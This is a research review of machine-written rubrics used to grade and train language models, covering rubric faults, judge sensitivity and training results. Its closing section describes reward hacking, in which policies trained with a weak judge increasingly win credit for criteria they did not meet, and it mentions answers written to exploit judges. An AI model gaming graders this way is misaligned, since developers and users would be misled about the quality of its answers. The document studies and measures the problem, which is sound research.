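| Misaligned | The criterion grades something the user didn't ask for, or assumes something false | "Recommends exercises to prevent headaches" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor criteria can make up for failing an essential one | 1.0 for the explanation, 0.3 for advising against ibuprofen |

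In the earlier study, the three experts also labelled the faults in each rubric. Machine-written rubrics more often contained subjective language (87%, against 53% of human-written ones) and bundled criteria (60% against 26%). Human-written rubrics were more often misaligned or rigid (63% against 20%). These percentages correspond to only about 30 machine-written and 19 human-written rubrics, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. Missing criteria were no more common in machine-written rubrics, although RubricBench found that generated rubrics omit about half or more of what people ask for. Different definitions of a missing criterion may explain this discrepancy. RIFT annotators look for requirements that the prompt implies, while many of the criteria that people add in RubricBench are ones the prompt leaves unstated.

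### Damaging sound rubrics

Aich and colleagues started from 60 expert rubrics for professional assignments such as reports (from the GDPval benchmark) and technical work at the command line (from Terminal-Bench). They produced 720 damaged variants covering the first eight faults. A program deleted criteria to create the "missing" fault. For the others, they gave a language model the definition of the fault and had it rewrite, merge or duplicate randomly chosen criteria (half of the criteria in the main comparisons). They tested bad weighting separately.

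They then computed 17 signals for every rubric, all of which can be calculated without an answer to grade. Some count criteria or measure overlap, and others estimate how relevant each criterion is and whether it concerns the core of the task. One is the average of Lawshe's content validity ratio, for which a panel of five votes on whether each criterion is essential.

The faults affected the signals differently. Hackable, rigid and misaligned criteria sharply lowered the average ratio, but missing criteria didn't lower it sharply because the ratio can't detect them. Ungrounded criteria barely moved any signal. Merging two criteria into one raised the average relevance, because a compound criterion covers more of the task. A rubric generator trained to maximize average relevance would therefore learn to write compound criteria, which are harder to grade consistently.

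A simple classifier that used all 17 signals identified the injected fault 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a language model asked directly to name the fault and 12.5% for random guessing among eight faults. Aich and colleagues conclude that the signals add information that a model's own judgment doesn't supply.

That comparison favours the classifier, which received the change in each signal from the undamaged original, while the language model received only the damaged rubric. In the main comparisons, deletion removed 7.3 criteria on average, duplication added 7.3, and merging removed 3.9. If the change in the number of criteria were enough to identify these three faults every time, and the classifier guessed among the other five, it would score 50%. A developer checking a newly generated rubric has no undamaged original, so the 75% isn't a good guide to how well the method would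 work in that case.

Real faults are also subtler than faults a model creates on request. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, asked five models to look for the original eight faults in physicians' rubrics. The models agreed poorly on where the faults were (average kappa 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the fault), although they agreed well (0.74 to 0.88) when they used the same rubrics to grade answers. In Qi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 found none of the rubrics that the human experts had labelled hackable.

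### A panel without people

GPT-5.5, a language model, plays all five members of the panel used to calculate the content validity ratio. For a review of how ambulance crews handled heart attacks, the panel included a medical director, a cardiologist and a documentation auditor.

Aich and colleagues checked their three largest effects with Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found drops of similar size. The results therefore don't depend on a quirk of GPT-5.5. They might still depend on a quirk that language models share, and models may be especially good at noticing damage that a model wrote. These possibilities hardly matter for crude damage, such as a criterion that counts words, which a non-expert could reject, but they matter a good deal when the simulated panel disagrees with the real experts who wrote the rubric.

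Aich and colleagues compared the weights in the 60 expert rubrics with the panel's votes. In 12 rubrics the panel rated every criterion the same, so there was nothing to compare. In the other 48, the weights correlated only weakly with the votes, with an average correlation of 0.20. The correlation was negative in 10 of those 48, meaning that the experts tended to give more points to criteria the panel considered less essential.

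The study treats these 10 rubrics as weighted backwards, but the rubrics have only about 15 criteria each, and correlations over such short lists vary a lot by chance. If the true correlation were equally weak and positive in all 48 rubrics, roughly 11 would still come out negative. Even a clear disagreement with GPT-5.5 wouldn't show that the experts were wrong, since they knew the work and the model was predicting what people like them would say. A fair test would have a second group of human experts rate the same criteria.

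Another signal looks at the consequences of the weights. It is the share of the total score that an answer keeps if it fails one core criterion and meets all the others:

$$\text{score kept}=1-\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of the failed criterion, and a criterion is core if at least three of the five panel members call it essential. In the headache rubric, an answer that fails to advise against ibuprofen but meets every other criterion scores 1.9 of 2.9 points, or 0.66.

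The average in the expert rubrics is 0.95, largely because the rubrics are long. Any list of 20 equally weighted criteria gives 0.95. An average this high can still cause trouble in training. If an answer loses five points out of 100 for failing the core task, it can make up the loss by meeting two minor criteria worth three points each.

Aich and colleagues tested how the signals respond to bad weighting by moving weight from core criteria to the others in 35 rubrics, without changing the wording.

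| | No weight moved | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of weights with the panel's votes | 0.19 | −0.52 | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| Share of weight on core criteria | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Score kept after one core failure | 0.956 | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.996 |

The percentages are targets, and the procedure sometimes moved less weight than that to keep every weight positive. The correlation shows that the order is wrong but not how badly, while the share of weight on core criteria tracks the severity. A review of the wording alone would miss this fault, and only one of the 17 original signals changed, the only one whose formula includes the weights.

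### From a faulty criterion to a different score

Aich and colleagues' signals describe the rubric, so they don't show how much a fault changes the grades. As a next experiment, they propose training policies on clean and damaged rubrics and comparing the results. Dixit and Hosseini ran a smaller experiment on one fault, bundled criteria. They split existing bundles and had the same judge regrade the same answers. A criterion worth $P$ points with $N$ parts became $N$ criteria worth $P/N$ points each.

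Splitting a bundled criterion into separate ones should lower scores if it asks for "at least one of" several things, because an answer that includes only one no longer gets full credit. Splitting should raise scores if the criterion asks for "all of" them, because answers can then get partial credit. A judge that had only become more lenient would raise scores in both cases.

The predictions held on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark with 1,135 physician-written criteria. Splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points in the affected conversations, and splitting "all of" criteria raised them by about 19 points. On a mental-health benchmark where more than half of the "at least one of" bundles were penalties, splitting all the bundles tended to raise scores, as expected when the points are negative.

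None of this changed the ranking of the six models tested. That is reassuring for a leaderboard, which averages scores over hundreds of conversations, but less so for training, which compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose a criterion worth three points requires "at least one of blurred vision, sudden swelling, or pain below the ribs". Answers that name one symptom and answers that name all three both get three points, so under GRPO this criterion does not favour the fuller warning. If it is split into three one-point criteria, the answers get one and three points. Which version is right depends on whether the physician thought one symptom was enough, and Dixit and Hosseini leave that question to clinicians.

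### Editing an answer to satisfy a rubric

If an answer improves according to a machine-written rubric used as a reward, it should also improve according to an expert. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) test this directly in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*. They have a model edit an answer as little as possible until it passes every criterion of one rubric, then grade the edited answer with the other. They also do the reverse, editing the answer until it fails every criterion.

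For edits that aim to pass, the measure is

$$Q^{+}=\frac{\text{criteria passed after}-\text{criteria passed before}}{\text{criteria failed before}}$$

where all the counts refer to the rubric that played no part in the edit. For edits that aim to fail, $Q^{-}$ is the net number of criteria lost, divided by the number passed before. The counts are pooled over all prompts before the division.

In the headache example, the generated rubric is the original list of four criteria, and the expert rubric adds a fifth on the warning symptoms. Responses A and B each fail one expert criterion, because A doesn't explain the harm to the fetus and B doesn't give the warning. To make A pass the generated rubric, the editor adds the explanation, so A now meets the expert criterion it had failed. B already passes the generated rubric, so the editor leaves it unchanged and the warning stays missing. This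 gains one of the two expert criteria the responses had failed, so $Q^{+}$ is 0.50. To make both responses fail the generated rubric, the editor has them recommend ibuprofen and aspirin and drop the useful advice. A loses three of the four expert criteria it had passed and B loses all four, so $Q^{-}$ is 7/8, or 0.88.

Skalnes and colleagues applied the method to 105 HealthBench prompts with physician-written rubrics. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 5 wrote the generated rubrics, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote and edited the answers, and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged them.

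| Edit | Effect on the other rubric |
|---|---|
| Fail the generated rubric | Lost 55% to 70% of the expert criteria passed before |
| Fail the expert rubric | Lost 40% to 65% of the generated criteria passed before |
| Pass the generated rubric | Gained 11% of the failed expert criteria with Opus 5's rubrics; no significant gain with the other two |
| Pass the expert rubric | Significant gain only on Qwen's rubrics |

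The rubrics' scores moved together when answers got worse, but hardly at all when answers got better. The 11% is less than it might seem, because it is a share of the expert criteria that the answers had failed, not of the whole score. Opus 5's rubrics did significantly better than Qwen's here, but their lead over DeepSeek's could be due to chance.

Standard comparisons on the same data did not show this. All three generators did moderately well, and about equally well, on similarity of criteria and correlation of scores.

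One likely explanation is that both rubrics cover the same basics, which GPT-5.6 Terra already gets right, so the criteria left to improve on are those where the rubrics differ. Consistent with this, the generated criteria that the answers initially failed were less similar to expert criteria than the ones they passed, by about one point on a scale from 0 to 9.

The edits may account for part of the asymmetry. Making an answer fail a whole rubric cut it to between 42% and 62% of its original length, and a much shorter answer will fail many criteria of any rubric. Edits aimed at a single criterion show the asymmetry more convincingly because they shortened answers by only 8%. When the editor made an answer pass one generated criterion it had failed, no expert criterion improved in 82% to 87% of cases. When the editor made an answer fail one it had passed, no expert criterion got worse in 47%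 to 57% of cases. Even these edits changed about twice as many words when the aim was to make the answer fail. Deleting the same amount of text at random would be a good control, but the study did not include one.

### What the edits imply for training

Training rewards a policy for meeting criteria that it doesn't yet meet reliably, so the relevant edits are those meant to make an answer pass. Their results suggest that once a policy has the basics, raising its score on a generated rubric may improve its answers little or not at all by the physicians' standard. The same rubric could still help detect that a model has become worse, for example after a change to its instructions.

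The finding doesn't establish that the generated rubrics are bad. Passing the physicians' rubric didn't reliably raise scores on the generated rubrics either, so each kind of rubric contains requirements that the other lacks. The physicians might have endorsed some of the generated requirements if asked. This makes no difference to a developer who treats the expert rubric as the goal.

An edit also only roughly approximates training. The editor is given the criteria and meets each one in as few words as it can, whereas a policy is never shown them and learns from one score per answer over thousands of prompts. The policy may learn a general habit, such as asking about other symptoms, that also earns expert credit on prompts where the rubric never mentioned it, in which case the edits would underestimate the benefit of training. But a policy also has many more chances than a single edit to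 find wording that earns credit from the judge without helping the patient, and the edits would then overestimate the benefit.

Skalnes and colleagues repeated the test with answers from several other models, some much weaker than GPT-5.6 Terra, and found the asymmetry with all but two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20. This makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to strong models, even though one might expect weaker policies to benefit more because they still have basics to learn.

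### Changing the meaning or only the surface

Experiments like these rely on the judge to notice what changed. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on the narrow question of whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. The study involves no rubric, but many rubric criteria require the skill it measures.

The researchers made two kinds of edit. Some changed the meaning, by widening what the claim covers ("some" becomes "all") or by making it more certain (deleting "may"). Others changed only the formatting, register or order of clauses. Three annotators then compared each original with its edited version, without knowing which was which, and decided whether one claimed more than the evidence allowed. The researchers kept 246 changes of meaning and 96 surface changes for which a majority confirmed the intended effect.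 They excluded edits that lengthened a sentence, because the annotators couldn't agree on whether the extra detail changed the claim.

Each judge has two scores: invariance, the share of surface edits that leave its verdict unchanged, and sensitivity, the share of meaning edits that change it. Neither score is informative alone, because a judge that passes everything has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and a judge that reverses its verdict after every edit has the opposite scores.

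Seven judges averaged 0.945 on invariance and 0.319 on sensitivity. The judges gave grades, and Chen and colleagues set each judge's cutoff so that invariance would be at least 0.90, which partly explains the high invariance. The main finding is that, at that level of stability, the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes in meaning. Their verdicts still changed about six times as often after changes in meaning as after surface edits.

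| Edit | Verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to a related field | 44.5% |
| Removing a condition | 37.9% |
| Turning one observation into a general rule | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge such as "may" | 21.0% |
| Reordering clauses | 8.4% |
| Changing the register | 5.3% |
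| Changing the format | 2.9% |

All seven judges were less sensitive to added certainty than to added scope, though the difference was negligible for one. Most of them could therefore miss the overstatement in a medical answer that says a drug "will" harm the fetus when the evidence supports only "may".

These judges were mostly small, inexpensive models. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.561 on sensitivity, but it was also the least repeatable, giving the same grade twice for only 41% of items. Some of the others used so few grades that small differences could hardly show up. Stronger judges might do much better, and so might a judge with a specific criterion, such as "says that the harm is possible, not certain", although this helps only if the generator writes one.

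*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) had already combined meaning-preserving edits with rewrites that clearly violate the rubric, although Chen and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured judges' sensitivity before them. Chen and colleagues added much smaller changes of meaning and had people decide the direction of each change.

Researchers can also keep the answer fixed and change the criterion. Bagaria and colleagues reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria and checked whether the judge reversed its verdict. It did so in 17% of cases for one model's answers and 32% for another's. Even a perfect judge wouldn't always reverse its verdict, because an answer that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin". Still, the low figures suggest that this judge often didn't use the criterion it was given. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical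 Priors?* (2026), researchers reversed the numbering of a rating scale but kept the description of each level, and then converted the scores back. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the new numbering affected every judge to some degree. Yes/no criteria avoid this particular problem.

### Agreement without validity

Judges can agree perfectly because they all missed the same thing, such as a deleted "may", or the name Disprin, which two judges didn't recognise. The seven judges in Chen and colleagues' study came from seven different companies and still tended to miss the same kinds of edit, so choosing judges from different companies may not be enough to prevent shared mistakes. They predict that voting and repeated grading will make judges more stable without making them more sensitive, but they haven't tested this.

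Agreement with human labels is better evidence, but it can also mislead. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and sequences of letters. On four public sets of paired answers, they chose the preferred answer 55% to 67% of the time. The highest figure was for human votes in MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers. In RewardBench, which tests reward models, always choosing the shorter answer would be right in 60% of pairs. A judge could therefore agree with such labels two-thirds of the time while using very little of the answers' content.

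In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) revised a set of general rubrics and tested them with answers written to exploit the judge. The share of these answers that received high scores fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, but agreement between the judges barely changed (Krippendorff's alpha went from 0.53 to 0.52). Someone monitoring only agreement would have missed the change in validity.

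## What training on machine-written rubrics improves

Editing an answer to satisfy a generated rubric did little to improve it by physicians' standards, but training on machine-written rubrics has helped more. Small policies trained this way have scored higher on physicians' rubrics and on tests with checkable answers, and human experts have also judged them to be better. How much we can conclude about the rubrics from these gains depends on who or what measured them and on what the trained policy was compared with.

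### Medical advice and science questions

The best-known early results come from Gunjal and colleagues, who in 2025 trained Qwen2.5-7B with machine-written rubrics based on reference answers. In the main baseline, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Giving the judge the rubric produced policies that scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so for a model that gets 35% of the science questions right, 7% means about five more correct answers. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as accuracy and conciseness, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

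For closer comparisons, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. The table shows the policies' HealthBench scores.

| | Judge has no rubric | Judge has a machine-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% (shown to the judge) | 35.9% (shown to the rubric generator) |

Each aid added about 8 points alone, and together they added 12. The difference here between Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method and rating against a reference answer is only 0.3 points, although they say the rubric method was significantly better.

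The reference answer also mattered more than the size of the model that wrote the rubrics. When six models wrote rubrics without reference answers, the policies trained on those rubrics scored between 31.1% and 34.2%. Rubrics from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters worked nearly as well as those from one with 72 billion (31.9% and 32.7%). Giving o3-mini the reference answers raised the score of the policy trained on its rubrics from 32.4% to 35.9%.

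The details of the rubric's design had less effect. Using only the Essential criteria lowered the score by about 2 points, while removing the importance labels raised it from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls changed nothing, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because models are bad at anticipating which mistakes matter. Differences this small may be noise, since rubrics that the same generator wrote with reference answers led to scores of 37.2% in this set of runs and 35.9% in the other.

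### Following instructions

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used machine-written checklists to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on everyday requests. For each of 130,000 real user instructions, the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read several answers of varying quality and wrote a weighted checklist of the ways an answer could fail. It then scored pairs of the smaller model's answers on every item, with help from small programs where code could check the requirement. Training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers instead of numerical rewards.

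Liu and colleagues later trained the same policy with their OpenRubrics models, a rubric generator and a judge both trained from Qwen3-8B. The table combines results from both studies. The first three benchmarks measure how well answers meet explicit requirements, and the last two measure win rates against GPT-4, as decided by an AI judge.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
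|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| 72B judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork, a conventional reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| 72B judge with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| OpenRubrics | 79.9 | 82.9 | – | 56.1 | 38.8 |

The strongest evidence for checklists is the comparison between the two rows with the 72B judge, because both use the same teacher model and policy. The checklist improved every result, including an 8-point gain on InFoBench. Checklists were the only method in the 2025 study that improved on the untrained policy on every benchmark, although Skywork did much better on AlpacaEval. The gain on IFEval, where programs check the answers, was just 1.3 points, and Viswanathan and colleagues warn that scores on that benchmark varied between their models. Checklists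 written from the instruction alone gave no gain on IFEval.

Skywork also predicted which of two answers people had preferred in RewardBench much better than the checklists did, yet the policy trained with it met fewer requirements. Agreement with preferences therefore doesn't reliably predict how useful a reward will be in training.

The OpenRubrics policy also outscored the checklist policy on IFBench, a harder test of instruction following, by 33.7 to 28.2. In a separate experiment on HealthBench, training with the OpenRubrics reward raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 21.6 to 23.8, while training with the best other reward model raised it to 22.7. These gains are harder to credit to the rubrics because Liu and colleagues also changed the judge, and they trained both the rubric writer and the judge on preference data that included pairs labelled by programs similar to the ones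 IFEval uses. In the HealthBench experiment, the training answers were responses to the benchmark's own questions.

### Newer policies and better generators

The policies in these early studies date from 2024, and later ones start from a higher level. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) develops a rubric from a single query using synthetic pairs of answers, and tests it on three policies with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. On the measure where the two older policies improved most, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 19 points and the newer Qwen3-4B gained 3.5. One newer policy is limited evidence, but the large relative gains from 2025 may not carry over to current models.

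*Rubricon*, from October 2026, tests whether a better rubric generator trains a better policy. Its method drafts five rubrics, keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's, adds criteria for faults the rubric missed, and removes criteria that an evasive answer could satisfy. GPT-5.1 wrote rubrics using this method and several others, and the paper compared how these rubrics and expert rubrics ranked answers from eight models. The rank correlation with the expert rubrics, averaged over four benchmarks, was 0.43 for Rubricon and 0.39 for the best alternative, the refinement method of Shen and colleagues.

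They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts with rubrics from each of these two methods and tested the resulting policies on 500 other prompts, using the physicians' rubrics. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was the judge in both training and testing. The Rubricon policy scored 73.9% and the other 70.8%, a difference of 3.2 points before rounding (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.3). The interval accounts for variation from the choice of test prompts but not for chance differences between training runs. The method that agreed slightly better with experts also produced a slightly better policy, but two methods are too few to establish that agreement with experts predicts policy quality.

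### What each kind of gain proves

These studies measure success in different ways, and the table lists the main kinds from weakest to strongest as evidence that answers have improved.

| Who or what measured the gain | What the gain shows | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The training rubric and judge | The policy can learn what the reward favours | Irrelevant criteria or judge errors |
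| An expert rubric with a similar judge | The policy learned things experts ask for | Habits that the judge overrates under any rubric |
| A benchmark with checkable answers | The policy solves more problems | Better test technique, or a skill unrelated to the rubric's purpose |
| People who know the subject | Informed readers prefer the answers | Their own biases, or faults they can't see by reading |

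Training raises whatever score it uses as the reward, so a higher score on the training rubric is weak evidence that the rubric is valid. If the headache rubric gave a point for mentioning the fetus twice, the policy would soon learn to mention it twice. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) calls this rise guaranteed, and therefore checks the final answers with two judges from different model families, which see a reference answer but no rubric.

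The training score doesn't always keep rising. Rao and Callison-Burch trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on prompts from AdvancedIF, a test of instruction following, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell over the last two passes. Experts curated the rubrics, so the run isn't evidence about machine-written ones, but it shows that longer training can undo part of a gain in the training score itself.

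Rao and Callison-Burch measured ten checkpoints from this run on 81 validation prompts and reported the best one, which had improved from 0.756 to 0.795. They acknowledge that they used the same prompts to choose the checkpoint and to estimate its gain. This can exaggerate the gain. If training had done nothing and the ten scores had varied independently, the best would still have shown an apparent gain of roughly 0.02, about half the reported gain. When GPT-5.4-mini judged new answers, the gain was 0.023, which could easily be due to chance, as could the improvement on IFEval.

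A rubric written by other people, for prompts the policy hasn't seen, is a better test. *Health-SCORE* (2026) uses physicians' rubrics for this reason, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, whose verdicts agree with physicians' about as well as physicians agree with one another. That validation doesn't cover GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues used for both training and testing, or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which the Rubricon team used for both. A policy trained this way could learn what raises its judge's scores on any rubric. To check for this, the Rubricon team had two other models grade the same answers. Their policy still led by 2.7 points with GPT-5 mini as the judge and by 3.5 with Claude Sonnet 5, so its advantage doesn't depend on the training judge. Its absolute score does vary with the judge, since Claude gave it 57.1%, almost 17 points less than Gemini had.

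A high rubric score may be a weak sign that the work succeeded. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) compares rubric scores with checkable results for 770 attempts by AI agents at biological data analysis. Only 34% of the attempts in the top tenth by rubric score passed the check, and in the middle of the range, pass rates didn't reliably rise with scores.

Benchmarks with checkable answers avoid this problem, and several newer studies report gains on them. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) trains on rubrics based on scientific documents and finds the largest improvement on GPQA and smaller ones on two sets of mathematics problems. *QUBRIC* (2026), which rewrites the training questions together with their rubrics, reports an average gain of 6.3 points on three reasoning benchmarks not used in training. These gains would be unlikely if the policies had learned only how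 to get high scores from their judges. But a multiple-choice science test doesn't measure, for example, whether a policy now warns a pregnant patient about blurred vision.

### When experts read the answers

Human judgment is the most direct and most expensive evidence for open-ended work. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans. Llama 4 Maverick extracted goals and criteria from published papers, Claude Sonnet 4 selected ten criteria for each goal, and a frozen copy of the starting policy judged the plans. A 750-word limit kept the plans from simply growing longer.

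Twenty-five machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans from before and after training for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained policy's plan 70% of the time. All three experts preferred the trained policy's plan for 31 goals and the earlier plan for two. The average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The experts also considered 84% of the machine-written criteria necessary for a good plan.

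The experts were less happy with how practical the plans were. The trained policy won only 44% of comparisons on clarity and 36% on feasibility, because its plans had become more complicated. One of the judge's general guidelines asked for efficient use of money and effort. The judge rated the plans as improving on that too, while a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated them as getting worse. This seems to be largely the judge's error, since it had the guideline but misapplied it. The experts also only read the plans and nobody carried them out, so the study doesn't show which plans would have led to better research.

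Yin and colleagues' blind comparisons also favoured their trained policy, but experts had written the rubrics. Most other results for machine-written rubrics come from AI judges or benchmarks, which can miss the kind of loss that Goel's experts noticed. Mahmoud and colleagues found that factual accuracy can fall while a rubric score rises.

### Beating a weak baseline

A flawed rubric can still train a better policy than a less accurate reward would. The original headache rubric ranks two of the three pairs of responses as physicians would. A judge without a rubric might be swayed by length and rank only one pair correctly. Training on the rubric would then produce the better policy, but the rubric still wouldn't reward that policy for mentioning pre-eclampsia.

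How much a rubric appears to help can depend on the baseline. In Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment, the best machine-written rubrics beat plain ratings by 12 points but beat ratings against a reference answer by 4.2. The judge also matters. In another of their tests, rubrics beat plain ratings by 4.7 points with a small Qwen judge and by 0.1 with one twice its size.

Comparing a trained policy with its own starting point is an even less demanding test, which most reasonable rubrics might pass. In the Rubricon experiment, the starting policy scored about 61%, so the weaker method achieved three-quarters of the stronger one's improvement.

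### Does it matter that a machine wrote the rubric?

To isolate the effect of machine authorship, a study has to train the same policy on the same prompts with the same judge, once with machine-written rubrics and once with expert ones. Gunjal and colleagues did this on HealthBench. The policy scored 34.8% after training on physicians' rubrics, 35.9% after training on machine-written rubrics based on reference answers, and 32.0% after training on machine-written rubrics produced without reference answers.

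The first two nearly tied, which is impressive because physicians in the same project wrote the test rubrics, and that should have favoured the policy trained on physicians' criteria. But clinicians had also written or approved the reference answers, so the result shows that a model can turn an expert's answer into a rubric about as useful as the expert's own. Machine-written rubrics made without the expert's answer did about 3 points worse.

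In *ClinAlign* (2026), training on a model's draft rubrics for medical questions improved results, and training on physician-edited drafts improved them more, especially on HealthBench. Rubrics that a model generated from a set of extracted health principles then matched the edited ones on the same 7,034 questions. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) found a larger benefit from human help. On the hardest HealthBench questions, a policy scored 17.9 when the rubric generator could consult human-written rubrics for similar cases and 10.7 when a single model wrote the rubrics unaided. Some of that gap may come from copying the benchmark's style, since the human examples came from HealthBench. A system of several models came close to the version with human examples, at about 80 times the cost.

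In all three studies, the information available to the generator seems to matter more than whether a person or a machine wrote the final wording. However, all three rely heavily on HealthBench, so they show how well a policy learns to meet criteria written by one group of physicians. A stronger test would repeat each training run several times and have clinicians compare the answers without knowing which rubrics each policy was trained on. The Rubricon team tuned its training settings on the physicians' rubrics, then used those settings with the machine-written ones, but it reports no score for a policy trained on the physicians' rubrics that would allow a newer comparison.

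## How trained models exploit rubric rewards

Training on a rubric can improve a policy for a few hundred steps and then make it worse while the reward keeps rising. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the quality it stands for doesn't. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data and evaluation company Scale AI, studied this with machine-written rubrics in medicine and science. When a weak judge gave the rewards, policies increasingly earned credit for criteria they hadn't met. A strong judge prevented most of this, but AI judges that didn't see the rubric still rated the trained policies' answers below the original model's.

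### The rubrics and the judges

The rubrics come from a collection of about 110,000 that Li, Zhao and colleagues describe in *RubricHub* (2026). Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, separately write criteria from a question, a reference answer and a list of principles for good rubrics. A further model call merges their criteria. Finally, a model compares two high-scoring answers and adds stricter criteria that only the better one should meet. The medical rubrics average about 30 criteria, four times as many as Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics.

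Stricter criteria stop good answers from all getting the same score, but some merely require more text. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a RubricHub rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One of its 16 criteria requires a brief, direct statement of the age range. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two medical names for the condition, each used at least twice.

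Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. They did each training run twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers on the same rubrics but did not influence training. The table compares the two training judges' verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts on the original model's answers.

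| Training judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Verdicts giving wrong credit, medicine | Verdicts giving wrong credit, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |

### Credit for criteria the answer didn't meet

Part of any rise in reward is real improvement. To separate it from judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at criteria that the training judge has just begun to credit. Every 25 training steps, the policy answers the same 300 test prompts. A criterion is newly credited if the judge passes it now but failed it at the previous check, and the credit counts as wrong if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited weight that is wrong:

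$$E=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all prompts and criteria, and $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and each is otherwise 0.

Suppose a judge using the headache rubric with the added criterion on warning symptoms at first passes only the advice against ibuprofen. At the next check, it also passes the mention of paracetamol (weight 0.7), the explanation of fetal harm (0.3) and the warning (1.0). All three panel members accept the mention of paracetamol, and one accepts the explanation. None accepts the warning, because the answer only says to see a doctor if the headache gets worse. The exploitation rate is 1.0 / 2.0, or 50%. The measure is cautious because it doesn't count passing the explanation as an error, even though two members rejected it.

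| Field | Rate with GPT-4o-mini as judge | Rate with gpt-oss-120b as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

In medicine with the weak judge, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

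The rate is the share of new credits that are wrong, so it can rise even if the number of wrong credits doesn't. If 39 of 100 new credits are wrong at first and 39 of 60 are wrong later, the rate goes from 39% to 65% only because real gains have become rarer. Evidence that the policy had stopped improving therefore has to come from the rewards. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's average reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's reward peaked at or near the end of the run.

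The pattern was the same on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 used the physicians' rubrics to grade answers from the two medical runs on 1,000 conversations. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge peaked at 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Overtraining on the weak judge's rewards therefore erased only about a fifth of the gain.

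The 15% to 28% under the strong judge is harder to interpret, because the panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with about 3,200 human expert verdicts in each field, using macro-F1, which here gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, and the strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored 80. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and just under 75 in science. By this test the strong judge is about as accurate as the panel members, so some of the credits the panel rejected may have been correct. But the experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models, and a policy trained with one judge may learn that judge's weaknesses.

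### Three kinds of wrong credit

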